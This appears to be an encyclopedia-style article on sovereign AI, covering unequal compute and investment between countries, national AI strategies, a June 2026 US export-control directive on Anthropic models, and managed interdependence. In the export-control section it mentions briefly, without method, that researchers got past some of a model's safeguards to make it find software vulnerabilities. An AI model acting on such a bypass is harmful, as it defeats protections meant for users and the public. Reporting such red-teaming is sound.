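# Sovereign AI and unequal AI investment between countries

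## What sovereign AI means and how unevenly AI capacity is spread

Sovereign AI is a government's effort to control some or all of the artificial intelligence its country depends on, usually by funding domestic computing power (compute), models or data. The idea has spread because so few countries supply advanced AI. Companies in the United States and China make nearly all frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time), and the two countries also have most of the world's AI compute. Other governments want some of this capacity for reasons ranging from security to language. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index kept by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, listed 184 sovereign AI projects as of June 2026.

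Sovereign AI has no single agreed definition. CNAS counts a project as sovereign AI if a government backs it, ties it explicitly to national strategic interests and puts material public money into domestic compute, models or data. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI, defines AI sovereignty as a state's capacity to act deliberately and make independent decisions about how its jurisdiction develops, deploys and governs AI. A government that buys a supercomputer and leaves a foreign company to run it has a sovereign AI project under the CNAS definition, but perhaps little AI sovereignty under Stanford's.

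### The AI stack

An AI service depends on several layers of supply, known as the AI stack. Energy is the bottom layer. Meta's planned data centre in Louisiana, for instance, comes with three new gas turbines that have a combined capacity of 2,260 megawatts, according to records gathered by Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI's inputs. Chips are the next layer. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI, and chips from the American company Nvidia account for over 60 per cent of the world's AI compute.

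Data centres house the chips. Abu Dhabi's $3.54 billion "sovereign AI cloud" has more than 4,000 Nvidia processors and is operated by the American company Oracle. Developers use such chips to train models, which means adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the model performs well. Running the finished model to get answers is called inference. South Korea's A.X K1 is a sovereign model with 519 billion parameters. A consortium led by SK Telecom, with government funding, trained it from scratch in about 73 days on between 1,024 and 1,536 Nvidia chips. It is also an open-weight model, so anyone can download the parameters and run it on their own machines.

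Training needs data, and CNAS lists India's AIKosha among the national projects for supplying it. Applications are the top layer. They are the software people use directly, such as a tutoring program in a school or a system that helps a ministry decide who receives a benefit. Stanford HAI finds more room for small countries in this layer than in the lower ones, and cites Estonia's strength in education technology.

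Dividing the AI supply chain into six layers is a simplification. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide it into 14 layers and 137 elements, and show why a country's place in it is hard to determine. Companies headquartered in Switzerland are linked to nine positions in the chain, but activity in Switzerland accounts for only one. Vietnam has one position through its own firms and four through activity on its territory, including chip assembly and testing. Neither kind of link is enough by itself to give a government control.

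### From self-sufficiency to control over use

At one extreme, sovereign AI would mean full self-sufficiency, with every layer from the power station to the application under national control. No country has this. The United States depends on chips from Taiwan. China comes closest in ambition, with its own model developers, cloud companies and Huawei's Ascend chips. But Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an estimate that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

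Most governments that develop their own AI build part of the stack and import the rest. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) calls this "partial sovereignty" and compares how several countries do it. India develops its own language models and datasets but runs much of its AI on American chips and cloud services. France backs the model developer Mistral, which is building data centres in partnership with Nvidia. Singapore buys from both the American and the Chinese ecosystems and focuses its own work on governance, data, applications and a family of models for Southeast Asian languages.

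Under the loosest definitions, a country may own very little of the stack and still claim sovereignty, provided it controls how foreign systems operate within its borders. *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, a Tony Blair Institute paper by Song, Tsukioka and colleagues (2026), defines sovereignty as "agency and choice", meaning that a state can shape how AI works in its own institutions, has real alternatives among suppliers, and keeps a fallback in case one withdraws. This definition fits what most countries can afford, but it is so broad that a well-negotiated purchasing contract counts as an act of sovereignty. Song and colleagues themselves warn that technology firms now sell "sovereignty as a service", local hosting that gives an appearance of control while deepening dependence. For example, CSET reports that the Chinese company Zhipu AI markets "sovereign" AI infrastructure to foreign governments,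 which host the system on their own premises but still rely on Chinese technology.

### Where the computing power is

The most widely cited estimate gives the United States about 75 per cent of the world's AI compute and China 15 per cent. CSET and Song and colleagues both use these figures, and CNAS adds them together to give 90 per cent for the two countries. The three sources are not independent, since CNAS and Song and colleagues both credit Epoch AI, and CSET's numbers match theirs.

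Epoch AI added up the performance of GPU clusters, large installations of linked AI chips, by the country where they were located in May 2025. CSET's statement that the United States "controls" 75 per cent of compute goes beyond this data, which would count an American company's cluster in France as French. Coverage is a larger problem, because the database's 500-plus clusters made up only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of total cluster performance worldwide as of March 2025. Epoch AI still thought the overall distribution was broadly representative. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who used the same data, treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds because China's computing infrastructure is so opaque. Epoch AI has since retired the dataset.

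In October 2026 Epoch AI published a newer estimate that tracks chips instead of buildings. It estimated that since 2022 some 72 per cent of AI compute had ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself, leaving around 18 per cent for everyone else. The estimate relies on customs records, which is workable because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging. A Taiwanese news report on the release, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), adds that the American share of newly acquired compute rose to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. It also explains that China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number but only about 10 per cent by computing performance, because many of its chips are weaker models.

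China's figures of 15 and 10 per cent don't establish a decline, because one describes clusters standing at a single date and the other describes chips acquired over more than four years. The rise from 72 to 78 per cent is better evidence of a trend, because both numbers come from the same source. Smuggling adds a wide margin of error to the Chinese figures. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025 (one H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip). The middle estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of China's total compute.

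Ownership is even more uneven. Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count, though some of those chips are outside the United States. Governments own little of the total anywhere. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the paper behind the older cluster dataset, found that industry's share of AI supercomputer performance rose from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025. Only 32 countries host data centres built for AI, according to Song and colleagues, so about 160 depend on data centres in other countries.

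### Where the money goes

Investment is harder to compare than chips because the published figures count different kinds of spending. Stanford HAI puts private AI investment in the United States at $285.9 billion for 2025. *US vs China*, a website that draws on Stanford's figures, gives $12.4 billion for China, so the American total is 23 times as large. A paper from Chatham House, the London international affairs institute, puts the two countries nearly level that year, with private AI investment in the United States reaching $110 billion and Chinese AI investment heading for $98 billion.

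The American discrepancy most likely arose because Chatham House gave a 2024 figure as 2025's. The previous edition of Stanford's index put American private investment at $109.1 billion for 2024, which is very close to the Chatham House figure for 2025. This is a conjecture, since Chatham House doesn't define its number and a narrower count of deals might give a similar total. The Chinese discrepancy probably arose because Chatham House counted more kinds of spending. Its $98 billion is a projection of China's "AI investment", without the word private, so it may well include state money and what large companies spend on their own data centres. Figures for private investment generally leave both out and count what investors put into AI companies. The difference matters a good deal for China, where the state pays for so much. Each source's American figure is best compared with its own Chinese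 figure, because a ratio of Stanford's $285.9 billion to Chatham House's $98 billion would be meaningless.

Public spending on AI is smaller than private investment. Stanford HAI counts $20.4 billion in American government contracts and grants for AI from 2013 to 2024. For Europe, it counts $3.7 billion in public contracts over the same years, including $1.6 billion in the United Kingdom, $505 million in Germany and $320 million in France. Government spending described as sovereign AI is newer and very uneven. According to CNAS, the United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of what governments have disclosed, and outside the ten largest spenders a country's total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars. These totals somewhat overstate actual spending because they combine announced plans, signed contracts and money already spent.

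The Carnegie Endowment (2026), another Washington think tank, expects America's biggest technology companies to spend some $670 billion on compute clusters in 2026, about 2 per cent of US GDP. India's national AI mission, the main public AI programme of the world's most populous country, has a total budget of about $1.14 billion. The companies' expected spending in that one year is nearly 590 times as much.

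The comparison is rough. It understates the gap because the Indian budget covers several years and the companies' figure covers only one. It also leaves out private investment in India. The conglomerate Reliance plans a one-gigawatt data centre in Gujarat, which Epoch AI estimates would hold about 450,000 Nvidia chips, costing many times the mission's budget. But this is private money spent on American hardware, and it gives the Indian government little control.

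### Three inequalities

People who complain about "the AI divide" may mean any of three problems, and solving one can leave the others unchanged.

Countries differ most in the compute, capital and people needed to build frontier models. By Stanford HAI's count, developers in the United States had released 1,618 AI models by the end of 2025, compared with 849 in China and two in all of Latin America and the Caribbean. Stanford considers the figures for the lowest-ranked regions conservative because record-keeping there is poor. But the count also includes many small models, and frontier development is more concentrated than these totals suggest.

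A country doesn't need its own AI data centres to use such models. A hospital there can use a leading model over the internet, or run an open-weight one on a modest machine of its own. But the terms of access vary between countries, as does whether someone else can change them. The United Arab Emirates has secured American frontier compute, as Song and colleagues describe, by accepting export controls and limits on its collaboration with China. A country with less to offer may get worse terms, or may lose access if a foreign government or company withdraws it.

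The ability to build AI does not guarantee the gains from using it, in income, productivity and better public services. *US vs China*, citing Stanford, puts the best Chinese model only 2.7 percentage points behind the best American one in March 2026. Yet China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 per cent of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI. Revenue measures only the sellers' gains, and a country that trains no models could still do very well as a buyer. Song and colleagues expect wide deployment to bring many countries far greater returns than trying to train the most advanced systems, a reasonable forecast for countries that could not afford to train them anyway.

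An international fund that paid poorer countries a share of AI profits would narrow the gap in what countries gain from AI, but it would not change which countries can build it. Running an American open-weight model in a national data centre makes a country's access to AI more secure, though it brings the country hardly any closer to having a frontier model of its own.

### Racing to build, racing to deploy

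Inequality between countries also affects safety through competitive pressure, which is the incentive to deploy AI sooner or with less testing because a rival may deploy it first. This pressure can come from two different races.

In a race to build AI, countries compete to train the most capable model first, which few can afford to do. Chatham House describes the United States and China as competing for artificial general intelligence, a system that would give the winner a strategic advantage no rival could match. Almost any country can join a race to deploy AI, where the aim is to be first to put it to work in offices, ministries or armed forces, with foreign models if necessary. Abu Dhabi, for example, wants to be the world's first "fully AI-native government" by 2027 and is using Oracle's cloud to pursue that goal. CSET observes that for countries behind the technological frontier, quick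 adoption can matter more than sovereignty.

Developers and governments also neglect different checks when they hurry. A developer shortens the tests on a model before release, while a ministry puts a model in charge of benefit claims before anyone has checked how it fails on them, which can happen even if the developer tested the model thoroughly. A policy may also slow the race to train models while speeding up the race to deploy them. For example, cheap access to frontier models gives a state that is behind in AI capability less reason to train its own, but lets it deploy sooner.

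There are four competing positions on what governments should do. Supporters of building at home want each country that can afford it to pay for its own compute, models and data, so that no foreign government or company can cut off its access. Supporters of managed interdependence want each country to choose which foreign dependencies to accept and secure fallbacks for the rest. Defenders of a wide lead argue that the world is safer with frontier AI in a few hands, because a leader far ahead of its rivals doesn't have to rush. Supporters of spreading capacity and its benefits internationally respond that the gap itself gives countries a reason to race, and that leading states should narrow it by sharing what they have.

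## The case for building AI capacity at home

A government that builds its own AI will usually pay more for a weaker model than it could rent from an American company. Supporters think the benefits to defence, income, language or freedom from foreign pressure justify the extra cost. These goals require different purchases. A defence ministry may want a secure data centre full of the best chips it can get, while a language programme can do a lot with good text and a modest model.

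### Security and defence

The British government promised in its 2025 Strategic Defence Review to innovate "at a wartime pace", and it regards advanced AI as essential to the next generation of defence, according to Chatham House. One of the three parts of the UK government's *National Security Strategy 2025* (2025) is "increased sovereign and asymmetric capabilities". In June 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said that the most capable models now go into drones, counter-drone systems and cyber security, and that these are "the fundamental fault line for who wins and who loses in warfare", as Nolan (2026) reports in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*.

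An army that analyses its data on a foreign company's cloud may leak intelligence to that company's government, and the supplier might interfere with the system remotely. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, give this as one reason states want AI without back doors for their armed forces and critical infrastructure.

Cyber defence makes the argument more urgent, because a model that can break into a network can also help defenders find its weaknesses first. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, argue that access to frontier models is becoming part of national cyber defence. They cite tests by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in which the best public models went from almost no progress on a simulated attack against a company to completing more than half of it within eighteen months. A full attempt cost about £65.

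Woodward and Rogoyski also suggest what a country would lose if it had to fall back on an open-weight model. In a British and American test published in July 2026, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated intrusion on average, while the leading American models, with their safeguards off, reached step 28.5. But they describe the danger as a future one, since most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as unpatched software, which a ministry can fix without a frontier model.

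Israel has tied its AI National Program to security more closely than most countries have. Chatham House describes Israeli investment in military robotics and autonomous warfare, which serves the country's trade as well as its defence. Britain also takes the defence argument seriously, but its AI action plan leaves room for foreign computing power. The plan divides computing power into what the state owns or allocates, what private companies own on British soil, and what foreign partners supply.

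### Economic gain

A country that only buys AI may send the profits and the best jobs abroad. Tanner and colleagues report that governments fear becoming mere "consumers" of foreign products. Many sovereign AI strategies are partly industrial policies for this reason.

Britain announced a £1.1 billion plan for AI chips and computing on 8 June 2026 (Computer Weekly, *Starmer announces sovereign compute strategy amid £1.1bn chip investment*, 2026). Ministers expect the world market for AI chips to reach a trillion dollars in the early 2030s, and they argue in the UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* that winning 5 per cent of it would bring Britain fifty billion dollars of revenue. But the 5 per cent share is a hope, and not all of the revenue would be a gain, since the engineers and capital would otherwise have been used for something else.

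The plan does contain one well-aimed measure. According to the University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI*, it sets aside £150 million for an advance market commitment, a promise to buy a new kind of inference chip before anyone has made it. A young firm can show that promise to investors.

France wants the state to be a much bigger customer. In November 2025 President Emmanuel Macron called for a European preference in public procurement, and for sovereignty criteria when the EU chooses its AI gigafactories (very large data centres for AI). He argued that China buys only Chinese and the United States prefers American suppliers, while the EU alone has "a non-European preference de facto", as CSET quotes him. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) makes the same demand. The council thinks Europe has worked hard to supply chips and cloud services but hasn't done nearly enough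 to create buyers for them.

The European Commission's proposal of June 2026 was much weaker than France wanted. Nolan reports that only around 10 per cent of cloud contracts would be subject to a strong European sovereignty standard, and the rest would stay open to all suppliers. The economist Cristina Caffarra, who campaigns for European technology, said the Commission had weakened the measure under pressure from Washington.

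Whether a buying preference is good policy depends a lot on its size. Tanner and colleagues distinguish industrial strategy, which builds domestic capacity while foreign firms can still compete, from protectionism, which discriminates against them to promote national champions. Reserving a small share of contracts could give European firms a start, but reserving a large share would make hospitals and ministries use second-best tools to help those firms grow.

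Some economic motives are reasons to use AI more than to build it. Japan's approach is partly a response to "a sharp decline in the working population", according to Chatham House, but a Japanese factory short of workers gains about as much from a foreign model as from an equally good Japanese one. A data centre on national soil does not guarantee domestic profits either. The French AI and Digital Council warns that if American technology giants take most of the computing power in France's new data centres, they will also capture the value.

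### Language and culture

Singapore pays for SEA-LION (Southeast Asian Languages in One Network), a family of models for the region's languages. Tanner and colleagues report that one aim was to avoid a "West Coast American bias" in existing models. Commercial developers have little incentive to fix such a bias, because English text is the most plentiful and a language with a few million speakers adds few paying customers. Public money can pay for this work, as it does for broadcasting in minority languages.

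Other countries have made similar choices. Indonesia has Sahabat-AI, a set of open models "built by Indonesians for Indonesians", though Nvidia is a partner. Spain's Alia works in Catalan, Valencian, Galician and Basque as well as larger languages, according to Chatham House.

Taiwan's worry is more political. Tanner and colleagues explain that Taiwan developed its TAIDE model partly as a counterweight to Chinese models, whose developers must make them adhere to "core socialist" values. A Chinese model would handle the language well, so Taiwan's concern is the content of its answers.

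Governments can easily abuse this motive, because a state that decides which values a model reflects can also decide which facts it leaves out. Chatham House notes that non-democracies want control over what foreign models tell their citizens. For small democracies, though, language is probably the cheapest of these motives to act on, because a model for Basque or Javanese doesn't have to be among the most capable in the world to be useful.

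### Freedom from foreign pressure

South Korea announced $75 billion for sovereign AI in June 2025. Chatham House reports that the country's lead strategist wants "full-stack" sovereignty and hopes to escape the "neo-imperialism" of the American and Chinese technology race.

A country can put pressure on others through its laws. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can compel US-based companies to provide data that they store abroad. The Canadian government warned in a November 2025 white paper that such foreign legal claims put the country's data sovereignty at risk. Storing data in Canada doesn't remove this risk if an American company runs the data centre.

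American sanctions can also cut individuals off from technology. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, has been under sanctions since 2025 and can no longer use American digital services, according to the French AI and Digital Council. The council also cites Adobe's suspension of service in Venezuela in 2019, a weaker example because Adobe obtained an American licence within weeks to keep serving the country. Both cases involved ordinary software. Until June 2026, supporters of building AI at home had no example of the United States cutting its allies off from a frontier model.

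### The June 2026 export-control directive

On 9 June 2026, the American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive cyber security. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities.

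On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it, with immediate effect, to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to two of its models, anywhere in the world, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The rule covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models kept running.

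Lutnick relied on a law about emerging technologies and a rule against exports that might end up with military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, also dates the letter to 12 June and explains why it was new. The Commerce Department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. The AI Diffusion Framework of 2025 had covered models' parameters, but not the models themselves. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had also said that using cloud software remotely is not an export. It had no precedent for using these grounds against every foreign person regardless of country.

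Accounts of the government's motive differ. Lutnick wrote of a risk that foreign military intelligence would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to concerns about Fable 5, according to Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026). Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the conclusion, maintains that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. Foreign customers could not judge for themselves because the government had not published the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) noted.

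Allied governments reacted within days. On 16 June the French prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, announced that France would adopt a model based on technology from the French company Mistral. Kim (2026) reports in *Mythos Export Controls?* that Lecornu also said the domestic intelligence agency had chosen a French firm to replace the American company Palantir. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said the episode showed how vulnerable a country becomes when it depends too heavily on particular models.

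At the G7 summit in Evian on 17 June, Macron, a leading champion of European sovereignty, said it was a "good thing" that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier AI but called their reaction "strictly nationalist", Newsday (2026) reports. He promised more money for French AI as insurance in case international cooperation broke down. He also pleaded with Washington not to keep the best models to itself and explored ways to regain access to them through "trusted partners", according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026).

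On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" and for the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. Mayer Brown reports that the government approved the model's use by a set of American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained unavailable. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) notes that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

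Lutnick withdrew the whole licence requirement in a letter dated 30 June (quoted in Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July. When it announced this, it was still working with the government on giving other American and foreign partners access to Mythos 5.

The order in which access was restored should worry other governments more than the shutdown itself. Everyone lost the models at the same time, partly because Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreigners from Americans, but American organisations were the first to regain the model with the strongest cyber capabilities. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss had hurt allies' own cyber capabilities.

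### Weaponised interdependence

*Weaponized Interdependence*, a 2019 article by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, describes this kind of power. Global payments, internet traffic and supply chains run through a few hubs, because each newcomer gains most by joining the hub that everyone else already uses. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. It can also cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect.

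One of their main examples is SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT data to trace terrorist money. In 2012, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure. The same country can use the same hub both to gather information and to cut others off.

AI fits this pattern. The CLOUD Act gives American authorities a way to access data on American clouds, and Lutnick's letter cut off access to American models. CSET had already described most countries as caught in weaponised interdependence because the United States and China hold so much of the world's compute.

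Farrell and Newman add that a state needs suitable laws and institutions to give orders to a hub, and here the American position is less secure than the shutdown made it look. By the end of June, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada had sued to overturn the directive. Congress was considering a bill to give the Commerce Department power over remote access, and Mayer Brown observes that the bill would hardly be necessary if the department already had that power. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick whether he had followed the required interagency process. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of export controls, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law didn't require one.

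Legal doubt does little to protect foreign users, though, because Anthropic announced the shutdown on the day it received the letter, and courts take far longer to act. Commercial consequences may be a stronger restraint. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Nolan that unilateral control might increase American leverage in the short term but encourage allies to depend less on American AI later.

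Building at home protects a country better at some layers of the AI stack than at others. A supplier can end rented access to a model overnight, but a model stored on a government's own machines keeps working. Chips the government has already bought also keep working, although the supplier can refuse to send more. The French AI and Digital Council says that hosting data and compute on French soil would not prevent a "kill switch", or remote shutdown, on American services.

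### The Galileo precedent

Europe faced a similar choice over satellite navigation. The US military controls GPS, and until May 2000 it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate. European governments worried that Washington might degrade or cut off the signal in a crisis. In 2002 the EU decided to fund its own system, Galileo, despite American objections.

Europe paid for its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, without waiting to be cut off from GPS, and the benefits went beyond protection against a cut-off. In 2004 the United States signed an agreement with the EU to make the two systems' civilian signals compatible, and modern phones use both. When Galileo failed for about a week in July 2019, receivers kept working with GPS. Having both systems made Europe safer, and it would have been worse off that week if it had replaced GPS with Galileo.

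The same insurance costs far more in AI. A navigation satellite does much the same job for about a decade, while the cost of training a leading model grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, according to figures that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. If Europe spent €1 billion to match the best model one year and that trend held, matching the best model four years later would cost between €16 billion (2⁴) and €150 billion (3.5⁴). Delay also matters more in AI. Galileo was still useful when it offered its first services in December 2016, more than fourteen years after the funding decision, but a language model that arrived fourteen years late would be obsolete.

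Galileo was a joint project, and no member state launched its own constellation, so it is a better precedent for pooling resources than for building a separate model for each country. After the June shutdown, Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed that the EU combine computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and the United Kingdom, Nolan reports.

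### Chip sellers and the sovereignty pitch

Some critics think sovereign AI is largely a sales pitch. Nvidia's *'AI Maker, Not an AI Taker'* takes its title from a slogan of the British prime minister and announces that the chip company is hosting Britain's first Sovereign AI Industry Forum. Nvidia has also made deals in Vietnam, Japan and Indonesia, and promotes its Asian partnerships as respectful of national values, according to Chatham House. Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, told Nolan that talk of racing "plays into the hands of the people that are developing those technologies".

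This is a good reason to distrust the sellers, but it doesn't show that the risk is imaginary. The June directive took two products away from an American company's customers, even though the government that issued it wants to sell American AI abroad. Tanner and colleagues report that the US government has taken a 10 per cent stake in the chipmaker Intel and promotes exports of AI hardware and models.

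The objection is stronger against particular purchases. A country that loses access to an American model and responds by ordering American chips has shifted its dependence from models to chips. That may be an improvement, since the chips it already has will keep working, but the US government can still block the next order. Domestic suppliers also have their own interests. Mistral was reportedly in talks to raise $3.5 billion while French politicians were calling for more support for French AI. The University of Bristol, whose site carries the warning that "someone else holds the off switch", hosts one of Britain's public supercomputers. A finance ministry should ask every supplier, foreign or domestic, which kind of cut-off its product would keep working through.

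### One short interruption

Anthropic's Fable 5 became unavailable three days after its release and came back within three weeks. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access. But few of them can have come to depend on such a new model, and Anthropic's older models still worked. The interruption is a questionable reason to spend billions on building AI capacity at home.

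A domestic AI programme can be assessed as insurance against a serious cut-off. If *p* is the yearly chance of a cut-off, *L* the loss it would cause, and *r* the share of that loss that domestic capacity would prevent, the programme is worth funding when *p* × *r* × *L* exceeds its yearly cost minus the value of any other benefits.

The June episode is good evidence about *p*. The American government imposed a worldwide restriction without notice or an exception for allies, and its request to OpenAI suggests that the cause was wider than a quarrel with one company. The episode is much weaker evidence about *L* because it ended so soon. Woodward and Rogoyski expect the exposure to grow as models become more capable, which is plausible but not yet shown.

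The weakest term for many programmes is *r*. Nolan writes that Mistral's models lag behind their American counterparts, and the national supercomputer in Britain's new plan won't start operating until 2030. Neither would have replaced Fable 5 in June 2026. The shutdown did not prompt the largest recent plans, which came before Lutnick's letter, although their supporters now use it to defend them. The European Commission published its technology sovereignty package on 3 June, with a target of €422 billion in total investment and no confirmed source for the money, and Britain's hardware plan followed on 8 June.

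The best reply to the objection is that capacity takes years to build. No government can train engineers or connect a data centre to the grid within two weeks of being cut off, so it has to decide while the evidence is still thin, as Europe did with its Galileo satellite navigation system. This is a reason to start early on skills, power and computing, but a much weaker reason to try to build the most advanced models. A hospital that loses its AI supplier needs a model good enough to keep the service running, and that costs far less than the best model available.

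## The case for managing dependence instead of ending it

Supporters of managed interdependence share the builders' worry that a foreign government or company might cut a country off from AI it needs. But they think almost no country can own the whole AI stack, so each has to choose its dependencies. Tony Blair, the former British prime minister, writes in his foreword to the paper by Song and colleagues that full self-sufficiency is "too expensive, too slow and, for most countries, simply impossible".

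Researchers elsewhere have reached much the same position. CSET calls it partial sovereignty. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment essay, recommends "managed interdependence". *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava et al., 2026), a Stanford HAI brief, advises governments to stop treating sovereignty as a goal in itself and to buy whatever widens their choices while keeping access to the best models.

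Song and colleagues sort a government's options at each layer of the AI stack into control, steering and dependence. A government controls a layer when it owns it or has legal command over it, as Japan will with its FugakuNEXT supercomputer. It steers when it uses regulation, purchasing or technical standards to influence systems that others own. Steering works best for governments that suppliers can't easily ignore, such as the EU with its large market. Dependence can still be worthwhile if the government gets something in return, as Brazil does from its joint AI laboratories with China. It is much riskier when a ministry adopts a foreign system whole and employs nobody who could modify or audit it.

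*Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness* (Belli, 2026), also for Carnegie, offers a more practical test. A sovereign AI project should leave a country better able to switch providers, impose conditions on them and adapt the technology. A national data centre that works with only one company's software would fail this test.

### What the frontier costs

The main argument against self-sufficiency is the cost of frontier AI. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training costs grow by a factor of 3.5 a year. An earlier Epoch AI study found that they had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, and projected that the largest training runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. Woodward and Rogoyski's range of 2 to 3.5 also comes from Epoch AI's work, so it doesn't independently confirm these estimates.

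A leading developer also spends far more than the cost of its final training runs. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Some of this spending goes to serving customers, whose fees help cover the total, but a government starting from nothing would have few customers.

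Cheap electricity does little to reduce the cost of developing a frontier model. For models such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, Epoch AI attributed 47 to 67 per cent of development costs to hardware, 29 to 49 per cent to research staff and only 2 to 6 per cent to energy. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that European industry pays roughly twice the American price for electricity. On Epoch AI's breakdown, doubling the price of electricity would raise the cost of developing a model by 6 per cent at most. A country with plenty of power may attract data centres because it can connect them quickly, but low electricity prices alone won't make it a frontier developer.

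Woodward and Rogoyski say that a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts. They cite a consultancy as well as Epoch AI, but the figures are plausible. A server with eight Nvidia H100 chips draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, according to *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (Syed, Silaghi and colleagues, 2026), so 100,000 chips would draw about 128 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimates that cooling and other overheads multiply a data center's server power by around 1.3, which would bring the total to 166 megawatts. At Epoch AI's typical building cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, the cluster would cost $5.6 billion, slightly above the consultancy's range.

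Such a cluster is no longer at the frontier, although Woodward and Rogoyski call it the working unit of frontier compute in 2026. The leading data centres were that size in mid-2024. By November 2026 the largest known one, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, had about 550,000 chips with the combined computing power of 1.5 million older H100s. The EU plans four or five gigafactories with about 100,000 chips each. Even with equally good chips, each gigafactory would have less than a fifth of Colossus 2's computing power.

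Epoch AI estimates that a data centre with one gigawatt of servers costs about $44 billion, including $30 billion for computing hardware. It estimates that a site drawing one gigawatt in total, including cooling, costs about $30 billion because it can power fewer servers. Even the lower estimate is about 26 times the budget of India's national AI mission.

The hardware also loses value quickly. Epoch AI finds that a dollar spent on AI chips buys 49 per cent more performance each year. After three years, a government could buy the same computing power for about 30 per cent of what it first paid.

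The same progress makes it much cheaper to follow than to lead. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. This estimate also traces back to Epoch AI, since the underlying paper's lead author, Anson Ho, works there.

Suppose a frontier model costs $500 million to train today. If costs grow by a factor of 3.5 a year, the frontier model a year from now will cost $1.75 billion. If better algorithms halve the compute needed to match today's model every eight months, they will reduce it by a factor of 2.8 over the same year, and better chips will make that compute cheaper by a factor of 1.49. A follower could then match today's model for about $120 million, roughly one-fifteenth of the cost of the new frontier model. This assumes that the follower's engineers are as good as the leader's and learn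 its methods within the year, which may be harder than raising the money.

Buyers also benefit from falling prices. Epoch AI found that the price of using a model of a given quality fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. A country willing to stay a year behind can therefore rent or build good AI for a small fraction of what the leaders spend.

### What governments have built so far

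The CNAS index, the fullest record of what governments are doing, lists 184 projects in 67 countries, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). Of those countries, 40 per cent have only one project. Infrastructure makes up 59 per cent of the projects, models 32 per cent and data 9 per cent.

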